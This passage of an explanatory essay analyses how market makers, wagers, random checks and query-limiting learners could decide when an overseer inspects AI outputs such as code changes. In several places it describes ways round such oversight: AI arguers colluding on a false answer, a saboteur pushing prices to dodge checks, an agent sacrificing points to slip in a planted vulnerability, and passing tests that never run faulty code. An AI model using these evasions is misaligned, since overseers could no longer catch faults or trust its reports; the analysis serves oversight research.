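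*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example of how paying for the immediate change in belief can go wrong. The buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. The seller has striking evidence that would raise this to 40%, and context that would bring it back down to 20%. Suppose the buyer uses the logarithmic rule with *b* = $10, but immediately pays the information's expected value under the new belief. The seller would earn $3.11 for the striking evidence alone but only $0.44 if they included the context, so they withhold the context.

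If the payment is settled only once the truth is known, the incentive reverses. The seller knows the chance is really 20%, so they expect to lose 47 cents on average by moving the price to 40% and to gain 44 cents by moving it to 20%. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh focus mainly on cases where the truth never comes out. They let an AI buyer inspect information before paying for it, and also buy further information about whether the first piece is worth having. They say the version for overseeing AI systems is still imperfect.

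### What one code change can cost

The operator's maximum loss depends heavily on the starting price. With *b* = $10, the figures for one code change are:

| Starting price of "faulty" | Most the operator can lose if it is faulty | Most the operator can lose if it is sound | Average, if the starting price is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.93 | $6.93 | $6.93 |
| 8% (flagged) | $25.26 | $0.83 | $2.79 |
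| 1% (picked at random) | $46.05 | $0.10 | $0.56 |

The last column is *b* times the *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. If outcome *i* occurs, the operator loses at most *b* ln(1/*p*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the starting price. If the starting prices are also the true probabilities, this happens with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the average is

*b* × Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(1/*p*<sub>*i*</sub>),

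and the sum is the entropy. For two outcomes it is greatest at 50%, where it equals ln 2, and it falls to zero as either outcome becomes certain. So the operator pays little, on average, to learn about something it was already nearly sure of. A wrong starting price costs more. If the operator starts a flagged change at 1% when the real chance of a fault is 8%, the average maximum loss is $3.78 instead of $2.79.

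The company could run such a market on each of its 10,000 weekly changes. If every market started at 50%, it could lose up to $69,300. If they started at 1%, it would lose at most $5,600 in a normal week with 100 faults, but it could lose $460,500 if a common cause made every change faulty. Starting the markets at a well-estimated price makes them much cheaper on average but raises the worst-case cost.

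One large market on all combinations of faults would let a trader bet directly that many changes share a fault. Hanson observed that its ceiling would be no higher than the total for separate markets on each change. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways for *n* changes to be faulty or sound, so the ceiling is *b* ln 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals *n* times *b* ln 2, the ceiling for one market started at 50%. But the prices are hard to compute. Chen and colleagues prove that computing them is "#P-hard" in all the combinatorial markets they examine, even when traders may make only very simple bets. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to verify, and nobody expects a fast general method.

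### How large a subsidy to offer

A small *b* keeps the ceiling low but makes the price easy to move. With *b* = $10, a trader can push the price from 50% to 60% by spending $2.23. With *b* = $100, the same move costs $22.31, but the ceiling for a market that starts at 50% rises from $6.93 to $69.31. A larger *b* also increases what an informed trader can earn.

Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, ask how much a decision-maker should be willing to lose. In their example, a farmer wants a rainfall forecast before deciding how much effort to put into planting. Local experts can study the weather at their own expense. The farmer sets up a private market in rainfall and loses money to the experts, but learns from the market price. The farmer should increase the subsidy until the expected loss from a little more trading equals the expected benefit of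 the better forecast. This is the value-of-information rule again, with trading losses as the price of the information. The model requires a signal that everyone can verify afterwards, such as the official rainfall figure.

In the running example, suppose a trader can spend $50 to learn for certain whether a flagged change is faulty. The trader's average winnings would be *b* × 0.279, so *b* must be at least $179 to cover that cost. The company would then lose up to $453 if the change is faulty and $15 if it is sound. Its average loss would be $50, the same as the cost of the investigation. The market saves money only if somebody already knows the answer or can find it out for less than the company can.

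For a change picked at random, *b* would have to be $893, and the company could lose about $4,100 on a faulty change, twice the $2,000 of harm the fault would cause. The company would also lose money on average, because the trader would need $50 and perfect information about such a change is worth only $20 to the company.

### Which formulas have a ceiling

Hanson's formula isn't the only one that limits the operator's loss. Chen and Pennock consider market makers that behave as if they had a utility function *u*(*m*), which says how much it is worth to have *m* dollars. Such a market maker adjusts its prices as it trades so that its expected utility never changes:

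Σ π<sub>*j*</sub> *u*(*m*<sub>*j*</sub>) = *k*.

Here π<sub>*j*</sub> is the fixed probability it assigns to outcome *j*, *m*<sub>*j*</sub> is what it will have if *j* occurs, and *k* is a constant. For a continuous and strictly increasing *u*, Chen and Pennock prove that the loss is bounded, whatever the value of *k*, exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- *u* is defined only above some minimum level of wealth.
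- *u* has an upper limit but no lower limit.

Under the first condition, the market maker can't make a trade that might take it below the minimum. Under the second, a huge loss in one outcome would push its utility there towards minus infinity, and no gain in the others could make up for it.

Hanson's rule meets the second condition, with *u*(*m*) = −*e*<sup>−*m*/*b*</sup>. If the market maker starts with no money, its expected utility is −1. No term π<sub>*j*</sub>*e*<sup>−*m*<sub>*j*</sub>/*b*</sup> can then exceed 1, so the loss in outcome *j* is at most *b* ln(1/π<sub>*j*</sub>), the same bound as before.

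A market maker with *u*(*m*) = *m* meets neither condition. Its prices never move, so a trader who knows a change is faulty could keep buying shares at one cent each. Ten thousand shares would cost $100 and pay $10,000.

Chen and Pennock also propose a market maker with logarithmic utility, *u*(*m*) = ln(*M* + *m*), which can never lose more than *M* if it starts at *m* = 0. Suppose this market maker and Hanson's both start at 50% with a maximum loss of $6.93. Near 50%, the logarithmic-utility market maker sells about 30% fewer shares than Hanson's for a given small change in price, so its price would be easier to move. Near 1%, where the price would be if faults are rare, it sells about three and a half times as many, so its price would be harder to move.

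Chen and Pennock find that if two market makers have the same worst-case loss, neither can offer more liquidity than the other at every price. The operator loses 1 − *p* on a share sold at price *p* if the outcome occurs. The most the operator can lose on that outcome is the sum of these losses as the price rises from its starting point to 1, so selling more shares at every price would increase that maximum.

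### Where and when the subsidy goes

The ceiling of *b* ln *n* limits the total subsidy but doesn't show which trades use it up. With *b* = $10, a trader who correctly moves the price from 50% to 51% earns about a fifth of a cent on average. Moving it from 1% to 2% earns about four cents, roughly twenty times as much for the same change in percentage points.

In *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) design market makers that spread the subsidy evenly. They measure how fast informed traders take money from the market maker when its price is out of date. A market maker is *uniform* if this rate, as a share of the money still in the pool, is the same at every price after adjusting for how fast news arrives. Among designs with the same total expected loss, a uniform one has the lowest worst-case rate of loss relative to the pool.

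No formula is uniform for every kind of question, because the rate also depends on how beliefs move. If beliefs move as they would when many independent pieces of evidence accumulate, the uniform design keeps the product of its wealth in the two outcomes constant, which makes it the same as Chen and Pennock's logarithmic-utility market maker with a 50% starting price. Moallemi and colleagues also show how to vary liquidity over time so that expected losses follow a chosen schedule. For example, an operator who needs an answer before Friday's software release could spend most of the subsidy by Wednesday.

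The theory assumes that prices move continuously as information arrives. This assumption may fit an election better than a code review, where one discovery can raise the chance of a fault from 8% to nearly 100% at once. The schedule also controls only expected losses, so actual losses may exceed the scheduled amount.

An operator may also want to stop paying for information that everyone is about to have. If a company publishes test results at five o'clock, a fast trader can read them and bet before the market maker's price adjusts. Closing the market just before five would prevent this, but in a market covering many questions it would also stop betting on the others. Dudík, Frongillo and Wortman Vaughan (2014), in *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information*, instead change the cost function just before the results come out. In many cases, their method removes the profit from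 knowing only the published result while keeping the information already in the prices and the rewards for other information. It also keeps a limit on the worst-case loss. The operator must know in advance when each result will become public, but doesn't need to know the result itself.

Dudík and colleagues separately consider information that gradually becomes less useful, for example because time to act on it is running out. Their market maker reduces liquidity for that information over time, so traders earn less from it. With a single yes-or-no question under Hanson's rule, the operator could do this by lowering *b* and adjusting the recorded number of shares to keep the price unchanged. Suppose the price of "faulty" has risen from 50% to 90% with *b* = $10, and the operator cuts *b* to $2. If the change is faulty, traders can earn at most $5.88 before the cut and $0.21 after it. The total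 of $6.09 is within the original ceiling of $6.93.

Raising *b* partway through can push the operator's loss above the cap. If the price had instead fallen from 50% to 1% before the operator raised *b* from $10 to $100, and the change then proved faulty, the early traders would have lost $39, but later ones could win $461. The operator would then lose $421.

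## Using bets to decide when the overseer looks

The limit on a market maker's losses does not include the cost of the check that settles the bets. A company that loses at most $6.93 to traders on one code change must still pay a reviewer $50. But bets can reduce the number of checks. If two informed parties are willing to bet heavily against each other about what a check would find, the overseer has a reason to check. When both accept the same odds, the overseer can often use those odds without checking.

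### Betting on the verdict

In Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), Alice and Bob want to convince a judge of opposite claims. The judge could evaluate their arguments but has little time, so the judge offers each an even $100 bet on the verdict. If either refuses, the judge can declare the case settled without a hearing. If both accept, the judge hears the arguments and decides. Because the bet is about what the judge will conclude, the judge can settle it even if nobody ever learns the truth.

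The judge can learn more by asking for odds. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a 60% chance of winning. Each should then pay up to $150 for a ticket worth $250 if they win. The judge sells one ticket to each of them, collects $300 and pays the winner $250. The remaining $50 pays for the judge's time, and it is the same whoever wins. If Alice puts her chance at *x* and Bob puts his at *y*, tickets worth *S* bring in a profit of

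(*x* + *y* − 1)*S*.

The judge keeps raising *S* until either the two sets of odds converge, and the judge uses them as an estimate without a hearing, or the profit is large enough to pay for a hearing. If Alice and Bob are each only 51% confident, the tickets must be worth $2,500 to produce a $50 profit.

A market maker pays for information and can lose a limited amount, while Christiano's judge cannot lose money because the arguers pay for the hearing. This gives the arguers a reason to avoid one. If each pays 60% of a $250 prize, they spend $300 in total and would save $50 between them by agreeing on the odds instead. Christiano expects them to do more research, consult an expert or buy the judge's opinion on one important point. But two AI arguers with a common interest could also save the $50 by agreeing on a false answer, which the judge would never check.

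### Sub-claims and attention points

Betting on a whole question saves at most one hearing, so Christiano applies the same rule to the steps of an argument. Alice might summarise a study, and Bob might respond that the study's analysis is too poor to count. They bet on which statement the judge would find more helpful in that argument, and the judge hears this smaller dispute only if the bets pay for it. The judge interprets each claim as they would have at the outset, so Bob cannot win by revealing that he meant an ordinary word in a technical sense.

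In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob dispute the number of trees in North America. If both know the facts, they can split the question by country, then by region, and so on until they reach a single hill that the judge can check. A lie about the total requires a lie about at least one of the parts. If each dispute halves the area, 20 disputes narrow a million hills to one. They should rarely get that far, because an arguer who expects to lose when the judge checks the hill should not bet on the total.

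In the full scheme, the arguers bet "attention points" instead of money. One point might stand for a minute of the judge's time, and the overseer issues only as many points as the minutes it is willing to spend. An arguer who runs out can make no more claims. The supply of points therefore caps the judge's total time, as long as the judge can predict how long each hearing will take. A hearing that took an hour instead of the expected ten minutes would break the cap. Christiano leaves open how to make these predictions. The judge might guess, or the arguers might bet on the length.

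Each bet also needs a limit, or who runs out of points will depend on luck. For *N* comparable claims, Christiano suggests staking at most about 1/√*N* of the pool on each, which is 5% for 400 claims. If the pool is 1,000 minutes, each stake can be up to 50 minutes, so the arguers can stake 20,000 minutes across the 400 claims, 20 times what the judge will spend.

The square root arises because wins and losses partly cancel over *N* independent even bets, so the typical net gain or loss is √*N* times the stake. For 400 bets of 50 minutes each, that is 1,000 minutes, the entire pool. Christiano's limit is therefore generous, and a careful overseer would want smaller stakes. With stakes of 1% of the pool, or 10 minutes, the typical net gain or loss falls to 200 minutes.

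### When odds reflect wealth

A common objection to using bets as evidence is that they also reflect wealth and appetite for risk. Suppose one arguer has $500 and another has $5,000. Both think they have a 60% chance of winning, and both care about percentage changes in their wealth (logarithmic utility). The judge offers each an even bet of $250. Each expects to gain $50 on average, but the richer arguer accepts and the poorer one declines. The judge then decides for the richer arguer, although the two are equally confident.

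Smaller stakes help, because the poorer arguer also accepts the bet at $25. Giving both sides the same number of attention points also removes the advantage of outside wealth, but differences in caution remain. Christiano acknowledges that points solve some of the problems of money and create new ones.

But small stakes also do little to deter bluffing. Christiano points out that Alice would probably risk ten cents to win one cent, whatever she believed, if doing so helped convince the judge. He proposes raising the stakes. A stake must therefore be small enough for a cautious arguer to accept and large enough to deter bluffing, and there may be no amount that meets both requirements. An AI agent that wanted above all to get one planted vulnerability accepted might willingly lose all its points to do it.

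### Settling bets by random checks

In Christiano's scheme the arguers largely control when the judge looks, which is dangerous if they share a blind spot or an interest. The overseer can take that control away by choosing at random which bets to settle. The company in the running example could open a market on each code change, let people trade, and then check each change with probability *q* = 5%. If it checks a change, it multiplies every gain and loss by 1/*q*, or 20. Otherwise, it cancels the bets and returns all deposits.

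A trader who moves the price of the correct outcome from *p* to *p*′ then earns, on average over whether the company checks,

*q* × (*b*/*q*) ln(*p*′/*p*) = *b* ln(*p*′/*p*).

This is what the trader would earn if the company checked every change, so a trader who cares only about average winnings has the same incentive to be honest. The company's expected loss is still at most *b* ln *n*. On a change that it does check, however, the loss can reach *b* ln *n* / *q*. For *b* = $10 and a starting price of 50%:

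| Chance of a check | Average checks per week | Average cost of checks | Highest expected loss to traders, per change | Highest loss on a checked change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | $500,000 | $6.93 | $6.93 |
| 20% | 2,000 | $100,000 | $6.93 | $34.66 |
| 5% | 500 | $25,000 | $6.93 | $138.63 |
| 1% | 100 | $5,000 | $6.93 | $693.15 |

If the company decides separately whether to check each change, it might check more than 500 in a week and pay out more than it planned. It can avoid this by drawing exactly 500 of the 10,000 changes at random. Each change still has a 5% chance of being checked, and the company can lose at most 500 × $138.63, or about $69,300, to traders. Checking every change would have the same maximum loss but cost 20 times as much to review.

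Traders bear more risk under this arrangement. The reviewer who moved the price of "faulty" from 50% to 80% could gain $4.70 or lose $9.16. With a 5% chance of a check, usually no check happens and the reviewer neither gains nor loses, but if one does, the same trade gains $94.00 or loses $183.26. The average gain is still $1.93 if the reviewer's belief is right. A cautious reviewer may decide the trade isn't worth the risk, and the company must collect a deposit of $183.26 to be sure a losing reviewer pays.

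A simpler method is to sell ordinary shares that pay 20 times as much if the company checks the change, and to keep the purchase price either way. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that traders then get the same average payoff and can lose only what they have already paid. But the operator can no longer know its maximum loss in advance. For example, a trader could buy 1,000 "faulty" and 1,000 "sound" shares for $1,000 in total, which leaves the price unchanged. The company would keep the $1,000 if it didn't check the change and pay out $20,000 if it did. Wang and Pfeiffer describe such a purchase as a lottery ticket with an average profit of zero. To cap the operator's loss, they suggest that it buy shares from traders instead of selling them, or that outside insurers take on the risk.

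### Why every option needs a chance

Suppose the company checks only the changes that traders consider more than 2.8% likely to be faulty, the break-even figure for a $50 check, and cancels the bets on the rest. To get a faulty change accepted, a saboteur can push its price from 8% down to 1%. The company then never checks the change, so the saboteur loses no money on the bet. Another trader could push the price back up, but the saboteur could push it down again for free. If every change instead had a 5% chance of being checked, and payments were scaled to match, each such push would cost the saboteur $20.79 on average.

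Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) study the general problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A *decision market* has a separate market for each option, where people bet on what would happen if the decision-maker chose it. In the paper's example, a manager can hire developer A or developer B. Market prices imply a 60% chance that A would finish a project on time and an 80% chance that B would. The manager plans to hire the developer with the higher chance and cancel the bets on the other.

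An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If the expert only corrects A's price, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert profits from the correction. The expert loses nothing on the lie about B because the manager cancels that market.

The manager can fix this by choosing partly at random. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with probability 95% and the other developer with probability 5%, and divides payments by the probability of the choice made. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* = $10, correcting A's price earns the expert 22 cents on average, whichever developer is the favourite. Lowering B's price to 69% costs the expert 31 cents on average, so the expert no longer profits from lying.

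Chen and colleagues prove that this randomness is unavoidable. A payment rule that makes honest prediction strictly best exists if and only if every option has a positive chance of being tried, whatever the final predictions are. If an option has no chance of being tried, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for any report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report. The theorem covers experts who care only about average winnings and consider one prediction at a time.

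Each option's probability must also stay above some minimum, because Chen and colleagues show that the operator's loss has no limit if a probability can come arbitrarily close to zero. The operator can calculate this minimum from its budget. If the largest payment before scaling is $6.93 and the operator can afford to lose $500, each option needs a chance of at least 1.4%. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a case where the choice need not be random. If people report their beliefs simultaneously, without seeing each other's reports, each may regard every decision as possible, so a rule with no randomness can still reward honesty.

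An overseer who is only choosing what to check can meet the requirement fairly cheaply. Suppose the 1,000 changes that look riskiest from the prices are the same ones flagged by the risk signal. The company checks all of these and a random 5% of the other 9,000, and multiplies payments by 20 for the second group only. The 450 extra checks cost $22,500 a week and catch 0.9 faults on average, which saves $1,800, so nearly all the money goes towards giving bettors a reason to bet honestly.

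The requirement is much harder to meet when the overseer can see the outcome only by accepting the output. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer now and then is not credible. Similarly, a company that has traders predict the effects of deploying a change would occasionally have to deploy changes they expect to be disastrous.

### Market making with a person's belief as the outcome

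*AI safety via market making* moves the human work into training. One model (the predictor) forecasts a person's final belief, and another (the trader) generates arguments against the forecast. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the person will end up 30% confident that a change is faulty. The trader presents a failed test, and the forecast rises to 70%. The trader then shows that the test was out of date, and the forecast falls to 35%. This continues until the forecast settles. Hubinger compares the trader to someone who can both bet on an event and influence it, so a stable price should already reflect every influence that anyone could exert.

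The person therefore supplies the final judgement only during training. Afterwards the predictor answers alone, so further answers take no human time. Hubinger also wants the trader to be able to expose a lie from a previous round by questioning the earlier version of itself that produced the argument.

A reader objected in the comments that market making requires the person to reach the right answer from the whole set of arguments. In AI safety via debate, an older proposal in which two models argue before a human judge, the judge only has to decide which argument is better. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, one side claims a total and gives the sums of the two halves. The other side picks the half it disputes, and after about ten such steps the judge has only a single addition to verify. In market making, the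 person has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the trader has to go through about a thousand additions.

Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's own answers. The trader might say that the predictor gives *x* for the first half of the list and *y* for the second, and the person would only need to add *x* and *y*. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, it will then be right about this one.

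The reader replied that this asks the person to trust answers they cannot verify, and that false answers can support each other. The trader might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger agreed that each claim must rest on simpler ones, and thought a person could in theory ensure this for any question a computer can answer. The reader doubted that a person could do so in practice, because outside arithmetic it is often unclear which of two claims is simpler. The reader added that in a debate the opponent can at least point out a short circular argument.

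Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. In each trial, the same model played both market maker and trader. The market maker answered a yes-or-no question with its reasoning and a probability. The trader wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and the market maker answered again after seeing the arguments. A trial ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the first and final answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

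Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, depending on the question set. For the other two families, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Results for individual models varied more. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on questions about justice, while gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

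These gains are weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. The experiment had no human judge. The market maker made the final judgement, though it wasn't trained to predict a person's final belief, and the datasets' labels were used only to score it. Each question took up to ten answers and nine arguments, so some of the improvement over the first answer may come from extra computation. The stopping rule was also loose, because probabilities of 0.45 and 0.60 count as agreement even though they give opposite answers. Gho and colleagues assume that both roles act in good faith, which an overseer of a possibly deceptive system can't assume.

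### Inspecting information before buying it

Someone offered information can't tell what it is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. An AI buyer can get around this by reading the information on the person's behalf and passing on only what it decides to buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend this idea because a buyer who has read one piece of information may still lack the context to judge it.

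In their recursive inspection protocol, the person posts a decision and sellers offer information at stated prices. An AI buyer reads the offers. Before choosing which to buy, it posts that choice as a new decision, and sellers can offer information on it to a second AI buyer. This repeats to a fixed depth. The deepest buyer then chooses first, followed by each buyer above it in turn, and each passes its purchases up to all the levels above.

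Passing everything up matters when, for example, a person is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. The first round of offers includes the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and the second includes the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the AI buyer uses the second-round fact only to decide which first-round facts to buy, the person never learns about boiling and settles for rice. If the buyer also passes that fact on, the person boils the legumes, which is the best option.

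Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an ideally rational buyer's expected result, as judged before it sees the offers, is at least as good with this protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information in the same way. The AI buyer makes the final decision about what to buy. The cost is the price of the purchases at every level plus the buyers' computing time, and the chosen depth limits the number of levels.

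Another proposed mechanism for training AI models gives a human evaluator the last word. Copies of a model take turns supplying information until none expects to gain by adding more. The evaluator then looks at everything together and rewards each copy for how much its contribution improved the decision, minus the contribution's cost. In equilibrium, the first copy supplies information that no later copy can gain by undermining, and the rest stay silent.

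That first contribution is not necessarily the best one. Suppose one copy of a model can truthfully report that a code change is faulty, which would save the company $2,000. Another copy can cheaply produce a misleading rebuttal, such as a set of passing tests that never run the faulty code, and exposing it would take a long review. If the review costs $500, a third copy would profit by supplying it, so the rebuttal would fail and no copy would offer it. If the review costs $3,000, no copy would pay for it. The rebuttal would then succeed, so the first copy has no reason to report the fault, and the company accepts the change.

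Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract example of the same kind. They hope to show that a decision falls short of the best possible one by at most some measure of the effort needed to defend correct information, but they have not proved this. Such a bound would limit harm instead of payments. It would be least useful for faults that take a lot of effort to demonstrate, and the evaluator must still be able to follow the defence.

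### Paying for evidence

A market price gives an overseer a probability but no reasons. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, change Hanson's rule so that traders also earn money by submitting evidence. The liquidity parameter starts at *b*<sub>0</sub> and falls as good evidence accumulates. If a trader's evidence lowers it from *b* to *b*′, and the trader moves the price of the outcome that occurs from *p* to *p*′, the trader receives

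*b*′ ln *p*′ − *b* ln *p*.

Logarithms of prices are negative, so lowering *b* makes this payment positive even if the price stays the same. At a price of 50%, evidence that lowers *b* from $10 to $8 earns $1.39 whether the change is faulty or sound. At a price of 99%, the same evidence would earn only 11 cents on average. The average payment is proportional to the entropy of the price, so it is largest at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

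The payments cancel as they do under Hanson's rule, and the operator loses at most *b*<sub>0</sub> ln *n* in total. The rewards for evidence come out of the existing subsidy. In the example, after the contributor has earned $1.39, later traders can win at most $5.55, for a total of the original $6.93.

In the version that sells shares, lowering *b* while the number of shares stays the same also makes the price more extreme. If "faulty" stands at 90%, cutting *b* from $10 to $8 raises it to 94%, even if the new evidence suggests that the change is sound. Other traders would then have to correct the price.

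If nobody can check the output, the market can use the evidence it collects to settle bets. Once it has a set number of pieces, it draws the winning outcome at random, with better odds for the outcome that has more support. The randomness limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence. If a trader holds 5 of 100 pieces, one setting guarantees that withholding them shifts the trader's probabilities by at most 5 percentage points in total. But at that setting, an outcome supported by all 100 pieces would win only 73% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that the overseer can ignore the draw and read the evidence.

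A language model decides which evidence to admit. Traders can challenge its decisions by submitting a written counter-argument and staking money, which they lose if the model doesn't change its decision. Transaction fees pay for the computing, which the *b*<sub>0</sub> ln *n* ceiling does not include. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a central point of failure. They also assume that traders already have their evidence, whereas an overseer would often need someone to spend hours finding it.

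People could replace the model, but it is expensive to get honest votes from people with money in the market. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) let a group of arbiters vote on the outcome and set the value of each share to the fraction who vote yes. Trading fees fund a payment to each arbiter who agrees with another arbiter chosen at random.

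Suppose one of ten arbiters holds 200 shares, and a false vote could raise their total value by $20. If any two arbiters agree 95% of the time, whichever answer is right, a payment of about $22 for each agreement is enough to remove the temptation to vote falsely. If they agree only 65% of the time, the payment must be about $67. Paying all ten arbiters would cost about $211 per question at 95% agreement and $433 at 65%, compared with $50 for one check by a reviewer who has no stake in the answer.

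## Worst-case limits on how often the overseer must be asked

Researchers in online learning, where a program makes a long series of decisions and learns as it goes, have proved limits on how many questions an overseer has to answer. These limits don't require an estimate of how likely each output is to be faulty, which is needed to choose checks by expected value. Many of them hold even if an adversary picks the questions, but they rest on other assumptions, some of them strong.

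### One human answer a day

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, a page on the website Arbital, Christiano imagines a system that predicts how a person would answer questions. The system answers 100,000 questions a day, and the person has time to answer one. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable. The problem is to choose which question the person should answer each day to keep the number of bad days as low as possible.

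Christiano measures errors by *log loss*. A prediction loses 1 bit if it gave the person's actual answer a probability of 50%, 2 bits if it gave it 25%, and so on. The system learns well enough that, over any series of answered questions, it loses at most 10 bits more in total than some good-enough predictor. A day can be bad only if the system's expected loss over that day's questions is at least 1 bit more than the good-enough predictor's.

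Suppose the person answers a question picked at random. On a bad day, the excess loss on that question averages at least 1/100,000 of a bit. The total excess loss can't exceed 10 bits, so the expected number of bad days is at most 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000, or about 2,700 years.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 queries to the overseer. Suppose there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equally plausible models, and each gives an odd answer to just one question, which is different for each model. Each answer from the overseer then tests only one model, so ruling out the wrong ones can take about 1,000 days at one answer a day.

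An overseer can match that figure if the system keeps a list of hypotheses that the overseer can inspect, and at least one in 1,000 is about as good as the good-enough predictor. The overseer then answers whichever question the hypotheses' predictions differ on most, which leads to at most 1,000 bad days. An opaque predictor, such as a large neural network, has no list of hypotheses to compare. Its loss on a question can be high even when it has nothing to learn from the answer. For example, if the overseer would answer by tossing a coin, even an ideal predictor has a loss of one bit. The overseer needs to know how far the system falls short of the good-enough predictor, and Christiano found no way to estimate this that works in the worst case.

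Random checking does even worse when a system splits questions into parts. A system estimating how many 100-bit prime numbers there are might split the question into one part for each possible string of opening bits. There are about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> such strings, and one absurd answer can spoil the total. The limit for random checking would rise to about 2.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> bad days. Christiano wants a limit that depends only on the 10 bits because it would stay at about 1,000.

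Christiano's companion post, *Active learning for opaque predictors*, explains why the guarantee should cover adversarial errors. A predictor might give some weight to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation that somebody controls. That hypothesis could match reality except in a few strategically chosen situations. A single human answer in one of those situations would rule out the hypothesis, but random checks would rarely include one.

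### When one predictor is perfect

If one of *K* predictors is always right, the overseer can avoid all errors. For each question, the system compares the predictors that have not yet been found wrong. If they agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it asks the overseer, uses the overseer's answer, and drops every predictor that was wrong.

The perfect predictor is never removed, so when the remaining predictors agree, their answer is right. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the query removes it. After *K* − 1 queries, only the perfect predictor can remain, so no further disagreement is possible. The system therefore makes no errors and at most *K* − 1 queries, however long it runs.

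With 1,000 predictors, the limit is 999 queries. At $50 each, they would cost the company in the running example at most $49,950, about what it spends every week checking flagged changes. But all 999 disagreements could arise on the first day, and the proof assumes that every check is correct.

The system could instead follow the majority of the survivors and learn the right answer after every decision. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the survivors drop out, so this can happen at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* times, or nine times for 1,000 predictors. The worst case is then nine errors with no queries in advance, compared with 999 queries and no errors. This limit assumes that the system learns the truth about every output without asking the overseer, for example because faults soon cause visible trouble.

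The system doesn't need all of those answers. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), Castro, Hellström and van Erven prove that the system can keep its average number of errors within log<sub>2</sub> *K* by asking with probability 1/log<sub>2</sub>(1/*s*), where *s* is the share of survivors in the minority. It then asks every time the survivors split evenly, half the time when a quarter dissent, and about 10% of the time when one in 1,000 does.

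Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* applies the idea to predictors that may be malicious. Christiano had proposed searching for questions on which the predictors disagree. Taylor worried that a malicious predictor could then deliberately disagree about a strange question that would do harm if a person were asked it. In Taylor's scheme, the system takes questions only as they naturally arise, so a malicious predictor can't invent a question, though it can still wait for a particular one. The system asks the person when the predictors with good records disagree significantly, then scores each predictor against the person's answer.

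The system may have to stop and ask at a bad moment. As a partial remedy, Taylor suggests forecasting which questions will come up and asking the disputed ones early. The search for these questions must be weak, meaning that it can't look inside the predictors or go through a huge number of possibilities. Otherwise, malicious predictors would regain some control over what the overseer sees. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of queries would be not much more than proportional to the number of predictors.

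### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had already defined a setting similar to Taylor's. The learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or respond "I don't know" and then receive the correct answer. One answer outside the margin makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a fixed δ. The number of "I don't know" responses must also be limited for any series of questions, because a learner's decisions can change which questions it gets next.

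In one example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one patron, the troublemaker, is there without another, the peacemaker. With 20 patrons, a learner that memorised whether each possible group fights might need more than a million answers. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner that eliminates hypotheses needs at most 379 answers. Its maximum number of queries depends on how many explanations are possible, which may be far smaller than the number of situations.

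Learning takes more queries when answers vary randomly. To learn the chance of a yes on one yes-or-no question to within ε, with a chance δ of failure, Li and colleagues need (1/2ε<sup>2</sup>) ln(2/δ) queries. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that is 738 queries about a single question.

Avoiding every error takes especially many queries when faults are rare. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 kinds of code change is faulty. A learner that accepts everything makes one error and then knows which kind to reject. A learner that must avoid every error has to ask about each new kind until it finds the faulty one, which can take 999 queries. For rules that require several conditions to hold at once, the gap can be exponential. With 40 yes-or-no features, a learner that can guess makes at most 41 errors, while one that can't guess may need on the order of a million queries.

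Even a small allowance of errors can reduce the number of queries greatly. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, prove that a learner allowed *j* errors needs at most

(*j* + 1) *K*<sup>1/(*j* + 1)</sup>

"I don't know" responses. For 1,000 predictors:

| Errors allowed | Most queries needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
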